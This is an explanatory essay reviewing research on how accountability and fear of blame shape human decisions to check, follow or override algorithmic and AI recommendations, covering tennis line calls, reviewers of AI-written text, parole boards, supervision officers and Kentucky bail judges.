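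*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, by Almog, Gauriot, Page and Martin, studies real decisions by tennis officials in 698 men's professional matches, 109 from before players could challenge calls and 589 from after. Hawk-Eye cameras recorded where balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could identify mistakes even in unchallenged calls. Officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, which appeared on the stadium screen only if a player challenged.

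Officials called more close balls in when their calls were subject to review. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. For balls up to 20 mm inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The figures below are unadjusted mistakes per 100 calls for balls within 100 mm of the line.

| | Without review | With review, before challenges | With review, after challenges |
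|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |

Almog and colleagues think the rules for correcting mistakes explain the direction of the shift. If officials wrongly call a ball in during a rally, the review settles who won the point. If they wrongly call it out, they have stopped play, and the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, a decision players can also dispute.

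Officials shifted toward mistaken "in" calls, even though challenges corrected 33.8 percent of those and only 21.6 percent of mistaken "out" calls. Fear of exposure alone would have pushed them the other way. If the two mistakes were equally bad for officials before review and the shift was a response to blame, an overturned "out" call must have been at least 1.6 times as unpleasant for them as an overturned "in" call. In the threshold formula, *a* and *b* therefore have to include both the chance of being caught and the consequences.

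After a public reversal, officials also became less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on later close calls in the same match, and the response was stronger after a wrong "out" call. Their shift toward calling "in" was 11.5 points larger after an overturned "out" call than after one that the replay upheld. This suggests that officials responded to being proved wrong as well as to being challenged. But players choose when to challenge, so the comparison can't establish cause.

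Officials didn't become careless when cameras could catch their mistakes. Their overall error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Errors fell for both serves and other shots landing 20 to 100 mm from the line, but rose by 7.3 points on serves within 20 mm, which are the hardest to judge by eye. Officials may have been more attentive where attention could help, while their shift toward calling balls "in" increased errors most on the closest serves.

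Tournaments did not adopt review at random, which weakens the causal claim. When Almog and colleagues restricted the comparison to events they observed both with and without review, the difference between the two sides of the line fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. A leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. The researchers still could not separate embarrassment from other causes, such as officials learning from the replays.

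Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. According to *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), the umpire calls a pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can then ask for an automated review, whose ruling the system displays publicly. Almog and colleagues cite two studies of that season. In one, umpires shifted their threshold within games when one side put more challenge pressure on them than the other. In the other, umpires adjusted their close calls after being overturned, but only briefly.

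### When accountability improves judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability virtually always influences decisions, though not always for the better. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed the experiments to work out when accountability reduces bias, does nothing or makes things worse. Accountability is most likely to help when people know about it before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect the audience to judge how they reached the decision instead of how it turned out. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

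*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested three ways in which people cope with having to justify themselves. People who know their audience's views and haven't committed themselves tend to adopt those views, which takes little effort. If they don't know the audience's views, they think through objections in advance. If they have already committed to a position, they spend their effort defending it. A reviewer who learns of an inquiry only after approving something is in the third situation, and may write a long justification without having examined the case any better.

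Few of these conditions hold for a parole commissioner whose decisions draw public attention only after a parolee commits a crime. The commissioner can guess what the newspapers will say and knows that they will judge the outcome. By contrast, a reviewer who must explain a random sample of decisions to an experienced colleague, before anyone knows how the cases turned out, has to prepare without knowing what the questions will be.

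Even under good conditions, accountability doesn't guarantee better judgment, because people can spend the extra thought on irrelevant details. In an experiment in *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), participants made predictions from useful information, which for some of them was mixed with irrelevant information. The irrelevant information weakened accountable participants' predictions more than other participants' predictions. This weakening is called the dilution effect. Reading the whole file could therefore lead a reviewer to override an accurate score more often without improving the decisions.

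Accountability can also strengthen professional habits. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff, accountable research and account staff gave market research more weight when making predictions, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Accountability increased confidence in both accurate and inaccurate predictions. If the same happens with risk scores, accountability might move judges and statisticians in opposite directions and make both more confident.

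### Experiments with language-model assistants

The older experiments mostly used instruments and alarms. A student in Skitka's task could glance at a gauge, but someone reviewing a fluent AI-written report has to compare its statements with the source material. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on this kind of review, with 1,370 participants in total.

In the first experiment, participants played marketing employees who decided whether to accept four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two contained errors. One claimed that the shop was open at all hours, and the other promised free shipping on every order. The high-accountability group had to verify the posts thoroughly, submit them to a manager and justify their decisions. The other group had to do only basic verification, and no manager would look at the posts. Because the groups were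 also told to check the posts to different degrees, a difference between them wouldn't isolate the effect of accountability.

Le and Kunz based their main analysis on how accountable participants felt rather than on which group they were in. People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, a tendency to neglect checking. Each additional point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 1.75 and the false shipping offer by about 1.6, but had no clear effect on acceptance of the accurate posts. After Le and Kunz controlled for complacency, felt accountability had no clear link to accepting any post. The pattern fits the older finding that people who feel accountable check more, but both results share a weakness, since random assignment did not determine who felt accountable.

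A second experiment gave similar results with 160 retail workers, who reviewed an AI summary that said customers liked the colour options, although no customer review had mentioned them. In a third experiment, participants who felt less accountable were again more complacent, but they did not rely more on the AI as a superior expert. This supports treating incentives and excessive trust as separate causes of accepting AI errors. In the fourth, which concerned a customer refund, the link between low accountability and complacency was clear only when the task was complex and participants also imagined having several urgent jobs, so accountability may matter most when checking is hardest to fit in.

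Experiments at the University of Pennsylvania examined "cognitive surrender", the researchers' term for accepting an AI's reasoning without review. Digital Today reported that 73.2 percent of chatbot users accepted wrong answers. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, accuracy fell to roughly 31 percent when the chatbot gave faulty advice, while participants' confidence in their answers rose. Rewards and immediate feedback reduced the tendency, according to Digital Today, and time pressure increased it. Participants improved without an audience, which supports the model's simpler claim that people check more when mistakes have consequences for them. The experiments don't show whether workers would respond as much to a manager's occasional criticism as participants did to payment and instant correction.

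Accountability can also make people rely on AI too little when evaluators can see how much they use it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour marketplace, where workers competed for contract extensions. Workers relied less on AI recommendations if a human resources evaluator could see their reliance. They did not compensate with more effort or better judgement of when to follow the AI, so they performed worse. Compared with workers whose reliance was hidden, they lost one in four of the cases in which a worker and the AI together would have beaten the AI alone.

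The workers feared that following the AI would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgment. They guessed at their audience's views and conformed to them, which is consistent with the 1989 coping experiment. They did this even though the evaluator could see that their performance had suffered. If a company tries to discourage rubber-stamping by tracking how often its reviewers override an AI system, it could therefore get more overrides without more scrutiny. If evaluators had seemed to favour the AI, workers might have followed it more.

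So the older results partly carry over. People who feel accountable still check more, and they still try to please whoever is judging them. The evidence is weaker that assigning accountability makes people accept fewer AI errors, and many of the participants were only imagining that they held the job.

### Judging the process instead of the outcome

Under outcome accountability, people answer for how a decision turned out, so bad luck can get them blamed for a good decision. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concluded that outside observers, such as managers, may blame the users of an intelligent system for bad outcomes when the users were right to trust it. It also warned that users of highly capable systems may interfere more than they should.

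Process accountability makes people answer for how they reached a decision, and it can apply equally to approvals and refusals. Suppose a superior checks a fraction *m* of the files and imposes a penalty *k* if the reviewer decided without reading. Reading is then worthwhile when *qda* + *mk* exceeds *e*, the effort of reading. The hurried reviewer in the earlier example gained only 0.0032 from reading, against an effort of 0.01. If the superior checks one file in 20, a penalty above 0.136 makes reading worthwhile. That is about a third of the reviewer's penalty of 0.4 for a harmful approval. The approval threshold doesn't change, because the penalty for not reading is the same whether the reviewer approves or refuses.

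Some evidence supports this remedy. The students and pilots who checked more in the 1996 NASA studies felt accountable for their strategies in using the automation, which is close to being accountable for a process. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent and told half of them that they would have to justify their decision strategy. That half shared more with the agent. However, sharing is a measure of cooperation, and people can cooperate with an agent without noticing its mistakes.

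The final experiment by Le and Kunz suggests the opposite. Participants used generative AI to resolve a warranty claim, and the researchers varied whether participants would answer for the outcome or the process. Complacent participants were less inclined to trust wrong AI output when they answered for the outcome than when they answered for the process. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that employees who answer for a process can treat completing the required steps as proof that they checked.

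The two literatures may be using "process" to mean different things. In Lerner and Tetlock's account, the person has to explain their reasoning to someone who can question it. Le and Kunz describe process accountability as following prescribed guidelines, which a worker can do without thinking. The tasks also differ. A superior can check a warranty decision against the facts of the claim, so the outcome is a fair guide to whether the employee examined it. A crime committed by a released prisoner is a much poorer guide to whether the release decision was made carefully, and when a prisoner is needlessly refused release, there is no outcome to judge. The case for process accountability is therefore strongest where outcomes are noisy or can't be observed.

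Even then, accountability may not correct excessive caution. The commissioner with a threshold of 1.2 percent would still refuse the prisoner with a 10 percent initial risk, because a clean file lowers that risk only to about 2.2 percent. A superior who asked only whether the commissioner had read the file would be satisfied. To change the decision, the superior would also have to ask why a 2.2 percent risk justified keeping the prisoner inside, and treat a poor answer as seriously as a poor reason for release. Neither León and colleagues nor Le and Kunz tested whether such questioning changes the direction of overrides.

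## Parole boards and the refusal of low-risk prisoners

Parole commissioners face real blame for their decisions, which experiments can only simulate. New York's board released just under 20 percent of the prisoners it considered between 2012 and 2015, even though the law already required it to consider risk. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, estimated how many more prisoners it could have released without increasing crime.

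### How many more prisoners New York could have released

Laqueur and Copus trained a statistical model on 4,168 men whom the board paroled in those years, using 91 facts about each man, such as his age, sentence and arrest history. The model estimates the chance of any arrest within three years of release, and the chance of an arrest for a violent felony. The researchers ranked everyone who came before the board by estimated risk and calculated what would have happened if the board had released the lowest-risk men first.

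The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for violent felonies. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to someone who is later arrested than to someone who isn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The commissioners had COMPAS scores but never saw the model's estimates, so the study measures how far the board was from releasing people by risk, not how often it overrode COMPAS.

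The model learned only from men whom the board had released. If commissioners noticed alarming things in interviews that the records left out, the men they refused would be more dangerous than the model estimates. Bail researchers dealt with this selective labels problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, but the New York data didn't identify the commissioners. Even the most lenient commissioner would probably have refused most applicants, so the comparison would not have shown how most of the refused men behaved after release. Laqueur and Copus therefore looked for refused men whose later behaviour they could observe.

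The researchers found 6,784 prisoners whom the board had refused and the prison later released because their sentences had run out, typically about nine months after their last hearing. The model accurately predicted their overall arrest rate but underestimated arrests for violence, predicting 9 percent when the actual rate was 11.7 percent. The researchers also looked at 2017, when the release rate rose to 31 percent and the board presumably freed some men it would earlier have refused. The model predicted that 15 percent of those released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 percent were. If the extra men accounted for the whole difference, their risk was about 50 percent higher than the model estimated. The model correctly predicted that 3 percent would be arrested for violent felonies.

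A weaker check used 3,642 men whom the board refused and then heard again by the end of 2015. From their records, the researchers estimated that they had an average 20 percent chance of release at the earlier hearing. The board released 24 percent at the later one. If facts missing from the records had made their release much less likely than estimated, the later rate should have been lower. But prisoners can change in two years, and the check doesn't show whether any missing facts were related to risk.

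To be conservative, Laqueur and Copus repeated their calculations assuming that refused men were twice as risky as the model estimated, a much larger error than any they found.

| 2015 | Actual | If the model is right | If refused men are twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate, with arrest rates no higher | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest within three years, with the same release rate | 33% | 10% | 17% |
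| Violent felony arrest within three years, with the same release rate | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The gains are large because the board's decisions were only weakly related to risk. Of the men it released in 2012–2015, 31 percent were arrested within three years, and 6.9 percent were arrested for a violent felony. Laqueur and Copus estimate that if the board had released everyone, the figures would have been 35 and 8 percent.

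The New York board's decisions don't fit the simplest version of the blame model. A commissioner who approved only very low-risk prisoners would release few people, and they would be the safest. The board released few people, but many of them were high-risk. Even if the refused men's risk is doubled, the researchers estimate that the board could have replaced 62 percent of the men it paroled with men less likely to commit a violent felony. Fear of blame could explain why the board released so few people, but not which ones it chose, unless blame also depends on something other than risk.

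The level of risk a board will accept may depend on the original crime. A new offence by a released murderer is likely to attract more attention than one by a released burglar, so commissioners would personally have more to lose by releasing a murderer who reoffends, and would accept less risk. About 1 percent of the men released after serving time for second-degree murder were arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12 percent of those released after third-degree burglary. Laqueur and Copus think this suggests that the board was punishing serious crimes, protecting itself from a political backlash, or both. They also allow that commissioners may have been poor at judging risk.

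The board approved murderers more often than other prisoners. Murder accounted for 18 percent of its grants and 13 percent of its refusals, which implies that it approved about a quarter of murderers' applications, compared with a fifth of all applications. It was strict with murderers only relative to their low risk. The average arrest rate among released murderers doesn't show how risky the next one released would have been, although Laqueur and Copus think the gap between murderers' and burglars' arrest rates is too large for this to explain.

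### The reasons commissioners gave

Heller and colleagues at the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy organisation, examined refusals using the COMPAS scores that commissioners had. In 85 percent of 168 hearing transcripts, the prisoner had low scores for violence and arrest. In 5 percent, the scores were medium or high, and the remaining transcripts didn't give them. Most prisoners had also taken education or vocational courses, and 74 percent had detailed plans for housing and work.

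These transcripts show that the board refused low-risk people, but not how often, because they all ended in refusal and there are no successful applicants for comparison. If 85 percent of the people who got parole also had low scores, the scores would have made no difference to the decisions. All the prisoners were serving life sentences, and the transcripts came from an organisation that supports people in prison. Heller and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is unrepresentative and probably overstates how often the board cites the original crime.

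Commissioners cited only the crime in 60 percent of the refusals, only public safety in 10 percent, and both in 30 percent. Of the refusals that cited public safety, 3 percent involved a prisoner with a high risk score for violence and arrest. One panel acknowledged a prisoner's low scores but wrote that they "must be weighed against the magnitude of your crime".

Parole boards may refuse low-risk prisoners because of lawful views about punishment or because they fear headlines. Refusal rates after a notorious crime by another parolee can help separate the two explanations, because the crime doesn't change how much punishment the next applicant deserves but does make commissioners more aware of what could happen to them if someone they release reoffends.

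### Massachusetts after the killing of a police officer

In 2008, six members of the Massachusetts parole board voted unanimously to release Dominic Cinelli, an armed robber serving three life sentences. One member had told him at his hearing, "You're a very, very, very high risk," according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. On December 26, 2010, Cinelli shot and killed a police officer, John Maguire, during an attempted robbery, and was also killed.

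Accounts differ on how the board members lost their posts. Pew reported that all six who had voted for Cinelli's release resigned, while WBUR's *After Board Shakeup, Parole Rates Down In 2011* (2011) reported that Governor Deval Patrick dismissed five of the seven members who heard the case. Patrick also appointed a new chair, Joshua Wall. The share of eligible state prisoners who won parole fell from 58 percent in 2010 to 35 percent in the first seven months of 2011. For prisoners in county jails, who had typically committed less serious crimes, it fell from 64 to 46 percent. The board paroled nobody serving a life sentence.

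The new board held 703 hearings for state prisoners and 2,403 for county prisoners in those months. At the 2010 rates, it would have released about 160 more state prisoners and 430 more county prisoners. Most of the people affected were therefore county prisoners with short sentences, who had little in common with Cinelli. Greater caution about violent lifers alone would not explain so many refusals.

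A change in the law doesn't explain the drop, because the legislature was still considering Patrick's sentencing bill that August. The board had held 8,828 hearings in 2009 and granted parole in two-thirds of them, so one murder should barely have changed its estimate of the average prisoner's risk.

The replacement of the members is harder to rule out as an explanation. None of those who released Cinelli had worked in law enforcement, and some legislators wanted to require such experience. Wall described the new board as criminal justice professionals who knew which facts to look for. They may have been stricter because of temperament or training, not fear. But Patrick replaced the members because of the killing, so if he chose stricter people, blame still affected the release rate, through his appointments rather than through individual members' fears. Comparing how any remaining members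 voted before and after the killing would help separate these explanations, but neither Pew nor WBUR reported individual votes.

Wall denied that the lower rate was a reaction to the killing and said that members decided each case on the facts and the law. Leslie Walker, who ran a legal service for prisoners, called it "the fear factor". According to WBUR, Terrence Kennedy, a defence lawyer on the elected council that questions the board, called it a natural backlash. These opinions don't settle the matter. Wall was appointed chair to restore confidence and could hardly admit to fear, while Walker could be expected to suspect it because she was a prisoners' advocate. Wall's denial could also be true of members who joined after the killing and had always favoured a high standard.

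The killing may have affected decisions even before the new members arrived, because Massachusetts limited parole until a new board was in place. The lower rate also caused harm that was not counted as parole failure, since more prisoners stayed until their sentences ended and then left without parole supervision.

### Victoria's tighter parole system

In the Australian state of Victoria, the number of people on parole fell from 1,763 in June 2012 to 981 in June 2016. Three women were murdered there between September 2012 and April 2013. Two of the killers were on parole, and the third had finished parole ten days earlier. In a report quoted in SBS's *Public faith in Vic parole board rattled*, the parole board's chair at the time, Elizabeth Curtain, acknowledged that parolees had committed very serious offences.

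Peter Couzens, who became chair in June 2015, attributed part of the decline to sentencing. In the Adult Parole Board of Victoria's *Annual Report 2015–16*, he noted that from September 2014 courts could combine longer prison terms with supervision in the community, and that they then set fewer non-parole periods, without which a prisoner cannot get parole. But about two-thirds of the four-year decline came before this change, as the number of parolees had already fallen to 1,233 by June 2014. Prison sentences of less than a year, which do not allow parole, also became more common over the period and may have contributed to the earlier decline.

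New rules were probably more important. In July 2013 a former High Court judge, Ian Callinan, concluded that the board was overworked, had no access to risk assessments based on appropriate tools, and was not risk-averse enough. The government adopted most of his recommendations. Prisoners now had to apply for parole instead of being considered automatically, and two panels had to approve anyone convicted of a serious violent or sexual offence. Requiring both approvals can reduce releases even if neither panel becomes stricter. If each panel would independently approve 70 percent of cases, only 49 percent would pass both.

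Blame led to these rules, so they don't disprove the accountability explanation, but they make it difficult to tell whether individual members became more cautious. Also, all but three of the people who served on the board in 2017–18 had joined since November 2013, according to the appointment dates in the Adult Parole Board of Victoria's *Annual Report 2017-18*.

The number of parolees is also an imperfect measure of refusals because it depends on cancellations. The board cancelled 761 parole orders in 2013–14, against 156 in 2017–18. Quickly returning a parolee to prison for a failed drug test is restrictive too, but the board had agreed to release that person. Couzens said the board was granting parole to a smaller proportion of applicants than before the reforms. In 2017–18 it granted parole in 803 of its 1,509 decisions to grant or refuse, or about 53 percent.

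Victoria is a useful comparison with New York because its parole board has no power to keep people in prison as punishment. According to the Adult Parole Board of Victoria, denouncing a crime or deterring others is a matter for the courts. The board may consider the original offence only as evidence about the risk of release. A desire for retribution could still influence a commissioner who didn't admit it.

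Tighter parole decisions by the Adult Parole Board of Victoria may have prevented serious crime. The number of people convicted of serious violent or sexual offences committed on parole fell 78 percent, from 60 in 2013–14 to 13 in 2015–16, while the number of parolees fell only 20 percent between the ends of those two years. Some of the board's extra caution was probably justified. But these figures exclude crimes that prisoners refused parole commit after their sentences end. The board warned that refusing parole could increase the overall risk of reoffending once prisoners left, and that offences on parole are easier to count than offences that parole prevents. A board judged by crimes on parole can therefore improve its record even when refusing parole only delays some crimes until after the sentence ends.

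### Criticism for refusing too many

New York's parole board came under pressure to release more prisoners. In 2016 the *New York Times* reported that the board had released fewer than one in six Black and Hispanic men at their first hearing, compared with one in four white men. In June 2017 Governor Andrew Cuomo appointed six new commissioners, and that year he decided not to reappoint three whose terms were ending. The release rate rose from about 20 percent in 2012–2015 to 31 percent in 2017 and 44 percent in 2018. Laqueur and Copus found that prisoners with hearings in 2016 and 2017 had similar recorded characteristics.

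The blame model predicts this change if needless refusals become more embarrassing. As in Massachusetts, though, the board had new members as well as new criticism, so the change doesn't show that the same commissioner would decide differently. It does make the legal explanation for New York's earlier refusals less convincing, because the statute still allowed the board to consider the seriousness of the crime. If the law had required those refusals, new commissioners could not have doubled the release rate.

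Laqueur and Copus estimated that the board could have released almost 50 percent more people in 2018 without raising arrest rates, even if refused prisoners were twice as risky as predicted. The board had already increased releases, but its decisions were still not close to being based on risk.

### Overrides by supervision officers

Officers who supervise people after release often use tools that recommend a level of supervision. Their overrides are easier to identify than a parole board's because each recommendation is on record. Raising the level doesn't keep anyone in prison, but it is still more restrictive because it adds reporting, checks and conditions.

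Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under US federal supervision. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) scored each person on 15 items and placed them in one of four risk levels. Officers overrode the result in 10.6 percent of cases, and about 99 percent of those overrides raised the level. Nearly half of the people whose results were overridden had been in the lowest risk level.

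Much of this was official policy. Rules allowed officers to raise the level for certain groups, including people convicted of sex offences, who accounted for 45 percent of all overrides. Officers moved 93 percent of that group to the highest level, whatever their scores. These decisions reflect the caution of the people who wrote the rules more than that of individual officers. But about half of the overrides were discretionary, and officers raised the level in about 98 percent of those. They had to justify each discretionary override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, so having to explain a departure did not make them even-handed.

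The overrides also made predictions worse. Among people whose risk level an officer changed, the AUC for arrest within two years was 0.67 using the original levels and 0.56 using the new ones. It fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides and from 0.66 to 0.51, hardly better than chance, for those based on sex offences. The most common reason for a discretionary override was substance abuse, which the PCRA already took into account, so officers were probably counting the same risk twice.

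Closer supervision could make a good override look like a mistake. If an officer correctly identifies a dangerous person and prevents a crime by watching him, the data will show a high-risk person who was never arrested. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overridden group's arrest rate was 15 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But that comparison counts the same people and arrests twice, so it can't rule the explanation out. The study also measured arrests for any offence, while officers who raised sex offenders' risk levels may have been worried about a rarer, more serious crime.

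*Striking a Balance*, a working paper by Assamidanov and Powell (2023), examines whether overrides changed behaviour after release. It covers 8,352 people on parole in Georgia who were randomly assigned to parole officers and whose scores were next to a cutoff between supervision levels. Its summary table lists 1,254 stricter overrides and 941 more lenient ones, but its breakdown by recommended level swaps the two figures. Only the swapped figures reproduce the averages reported for the whole sample, so lenient overrides were probably more common.

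| | Federal supervision | Georgia parole, near the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases overridden | 10.6% | 26% |
| Direction of overrides | About 99% stricter | Probably 43% stricter, 57% more lenient |
| Result | Less accurate risk ranking | Fewer arrests after stricter overrides, no clear change after lenient ones |

Stricter overrides in Georgia were associated with a rate of new arrests 5 to 8 percentage points lower over three years. Random assignment makes officers' caseloads similar, but it doesn't prove that the overrides caused this difference, because each officer still chooses whom to override. People given stricter overrides were older on average and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, though more convictions for violence, so they may have been less likely to be arrested anyway. Assamidanov and Powell argue that the bias should run the other way, because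 officers give stricter overrides to people they consider dangerous. But someone an officer fears will commit a violent crime, which is rare, can still be less likely than a drug user to be arrested for any crime.

Georgia isn't the only exception to the federal pattern. Cohen and colleagues cite a Canadian study by Guay and Parent in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and those overrides also made predictions less accurate. So officials who can be blamed for a supervised person's crime don't always choose the stricter option. One possible reason is that an officer who raises the level may have to carry out the extra visits and checks, while a commissioner who refuses parole doesn't have to run the prison. A busy officer would then have a reason to be lenient, but none of these studies measured officers' workloads. A better test of the effect on crime would use Georgia's random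 assignment to compare everyone assigned to officers who often raise levels with everyone assigned to officers who rarely do.

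## When following the algorithm is the safe choice

Low COMPAS scores didn't persuade New York's parole commissioners to release many prisoners, perhaps partly because the scores didn't protect them from blame. If a man they had paroled killed someone, they would still have had to explain why they let him out. Other officials can say they followed the advice of a legislature or an agency's software. Cover is the protection from blame that comes from following a recommendation. When officials have enough of it, the fear of blame that makes others resist an algorithm can make them accept it.

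### What cover does to the threshold

In the blame model, a commissioner with a penalty of *a* = 4 for a harmful approval and *b* = 0.05 for a needless refusal approves release only when the risk is below about 0.012. Suppose a tool recommends release, and the commissioner bears only half the blame for following it if the prisoner commits a crime. The penalty for a harmful approval falls from 4 to 2, and the threshold roughly doubles to 0.05/2.05, or about 0.024. In general, if following the recommendation removes a share *c* of the penalty for a harmful approval, the threshold becomes *b*/((1 − *c*)*a* + *b*).

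Even with a doubled threshold, the commissioner still refuses a prisoner with a 10 percent risk. The commissioner would release that prisoner only if *a* fell below 0.45, which means cover would have to remove about 89 percent of the blame. The same cover has a much larger effect on a decision-maker who is also blamed for needless refusals. If *b* is 1, halving *a* raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.33, and everyone whose risk lies between those figures is now released.

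A recommendation to refuse can have the opposite effect, because an official who goes against it and turns out to be wrong has ignored a warning. If that raises the penalty from 4 to 8, the threshold of the official with *b* = 1 falls from 0.20 to 0.11. The commissioner's threshold falls too, from 0.012 to 0.006, but this makes little difference because the commissioner was already refusing nearly everyone.

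Cover also gives reviewers less reason to read the file. In the earlier example, where one case in 100 was harmful, a reviewer stopped looking closely once *a* fell below 1.25. If the penalty was 4, cover that removed more than about 69 percent of it would lead a reviewer who had read every file to approve them unread. The protection that makes an overcautious commissioner more willing to release people could therefore lead a careful reviewer to stop checking.

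### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky is a useful place to study whether recommendations protect judges from blame, because judges there had risk levels before they had recommendations. After an arrest, a court employee interviewed the defendant, calculated the score and described the case to a judge by phone, usually within a day. The judge set bail in a few minutes. A June 2011 law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

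Albright compares two theories of how the recommendation would affect judges. If it only informs them about risk, it should not change their decisions, because they already knew the risk level. If it protects them from some of the consequences of a visible mistake, they should require money bail less often from low- and moderate-risk defendants, and their treatment of high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, should stay the same.

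The data cover about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. About 90 percent of the cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had required no money bail in only 32 percent of all cases. The recommendation was therefore much more lenient than existing practice. To match what judges were doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4, not below 14.

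Albright first used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Among low- and moderate-risk cases, the rate of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31 percent. The rate rose by between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

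The second design, difference-in-discontinuities, uses only cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The recommendation did not cause all of that gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cutoff were more likely to have a past felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, or about 40 percent of the 16 percent rate among defendants who scored 14.

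The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have done before. To estimate how often they already had, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label was associated with a gap of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives the range of 30 to 40 percent.

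Another check looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had a score of zero. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label gave judges no new information. Even so, the share for whom judges required no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Some doubts remain. The law was about 150 pages long and also directed police to cite people instead of arresting them for many minor offences. Albright removed those offences from the sample, but another provision could have affected lower-risk defendants in particular. The data cover less than three months before the law took effect, so it is hard to rule out an existing trend.

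A bigger problem is that nobody measured blame. Judges can learn what the state wants from a legislature's recommendation, and some may have complied out of respect for the law without thinking about their reputations. Others may have taken the recommended option because it needed no explanation. In a summary on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would include these possibilities.

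After a 15-point rise from 31 percent, the judges still required money in roughly half the cases where the law recommended against it, so they weren't simply obeying. Partial protection from blame would produce this result, because it would raise the judges' threshold for requiring money, but not as far as the legislature's.

### Whether the public gives officials cover

Officials often talk as if following a rule or an algorithm protects them from blame. Albright cites reports that New York City judges told people in court that they were releasing defendants only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had been inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

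Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised the judge, who either followed the advice or went against it. Participants rated how much the judge was to blame.

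In the first experiment, which combined two US samples totaling about 2,800 people, following an algorithm that recommended probation did not protect the judge from blame. Participants blamed that judge slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 9 percent of the scale. They blamed a judge who had ignored a recommendation of jail about 6 percent more, and the difference between these two judges wasn't statistically significant. Participants blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less. In a second experiment with 1,423 people, the differences were smaller and no longer significant.

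The second experiment also suggested why following the algorithm might not protect a judge from blame. Some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the duty to use independent judgment, and they blamed the judge more for it. When the judge went against the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least.

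These results count against the idea that ordinary voters excuse officials for following software. They are weaker evidence against the cover explanation in Kentucky, where the recommendation came from the legislature, so a judge could point to a statute and not just a computer, as the fictional judge had to. Judges may also care more about what colleagues, prosecutors or newspapers will say than about the average voter. They may overestimate how much protection a recommendation provides, and that mistaken belief would affect their decisions as much as a correct one. The experiment covered only mistaken releases, not needless jailing.

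For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in the United States and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Judges described fearing that someone they released would hurt a person and appear on the news. Some mentioned a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in it the next day. They described no similar accountability for detaining a low-risk defendant.

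Judges used the scores selectively. They cited a score when it supported the decision they wanted, and when it didn't, they often announced that they were ruling "despite" it. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, detained a man charged with a felony battery involving a high-capacity gun magazine. When the man's lawyer pointed to his low score, the judge replied that the nature of the charge outweighed it. Esthappan concludes that judges face no political consequences for being harsher than the score, but can face them for being more lenient if the defendant is arrested again.

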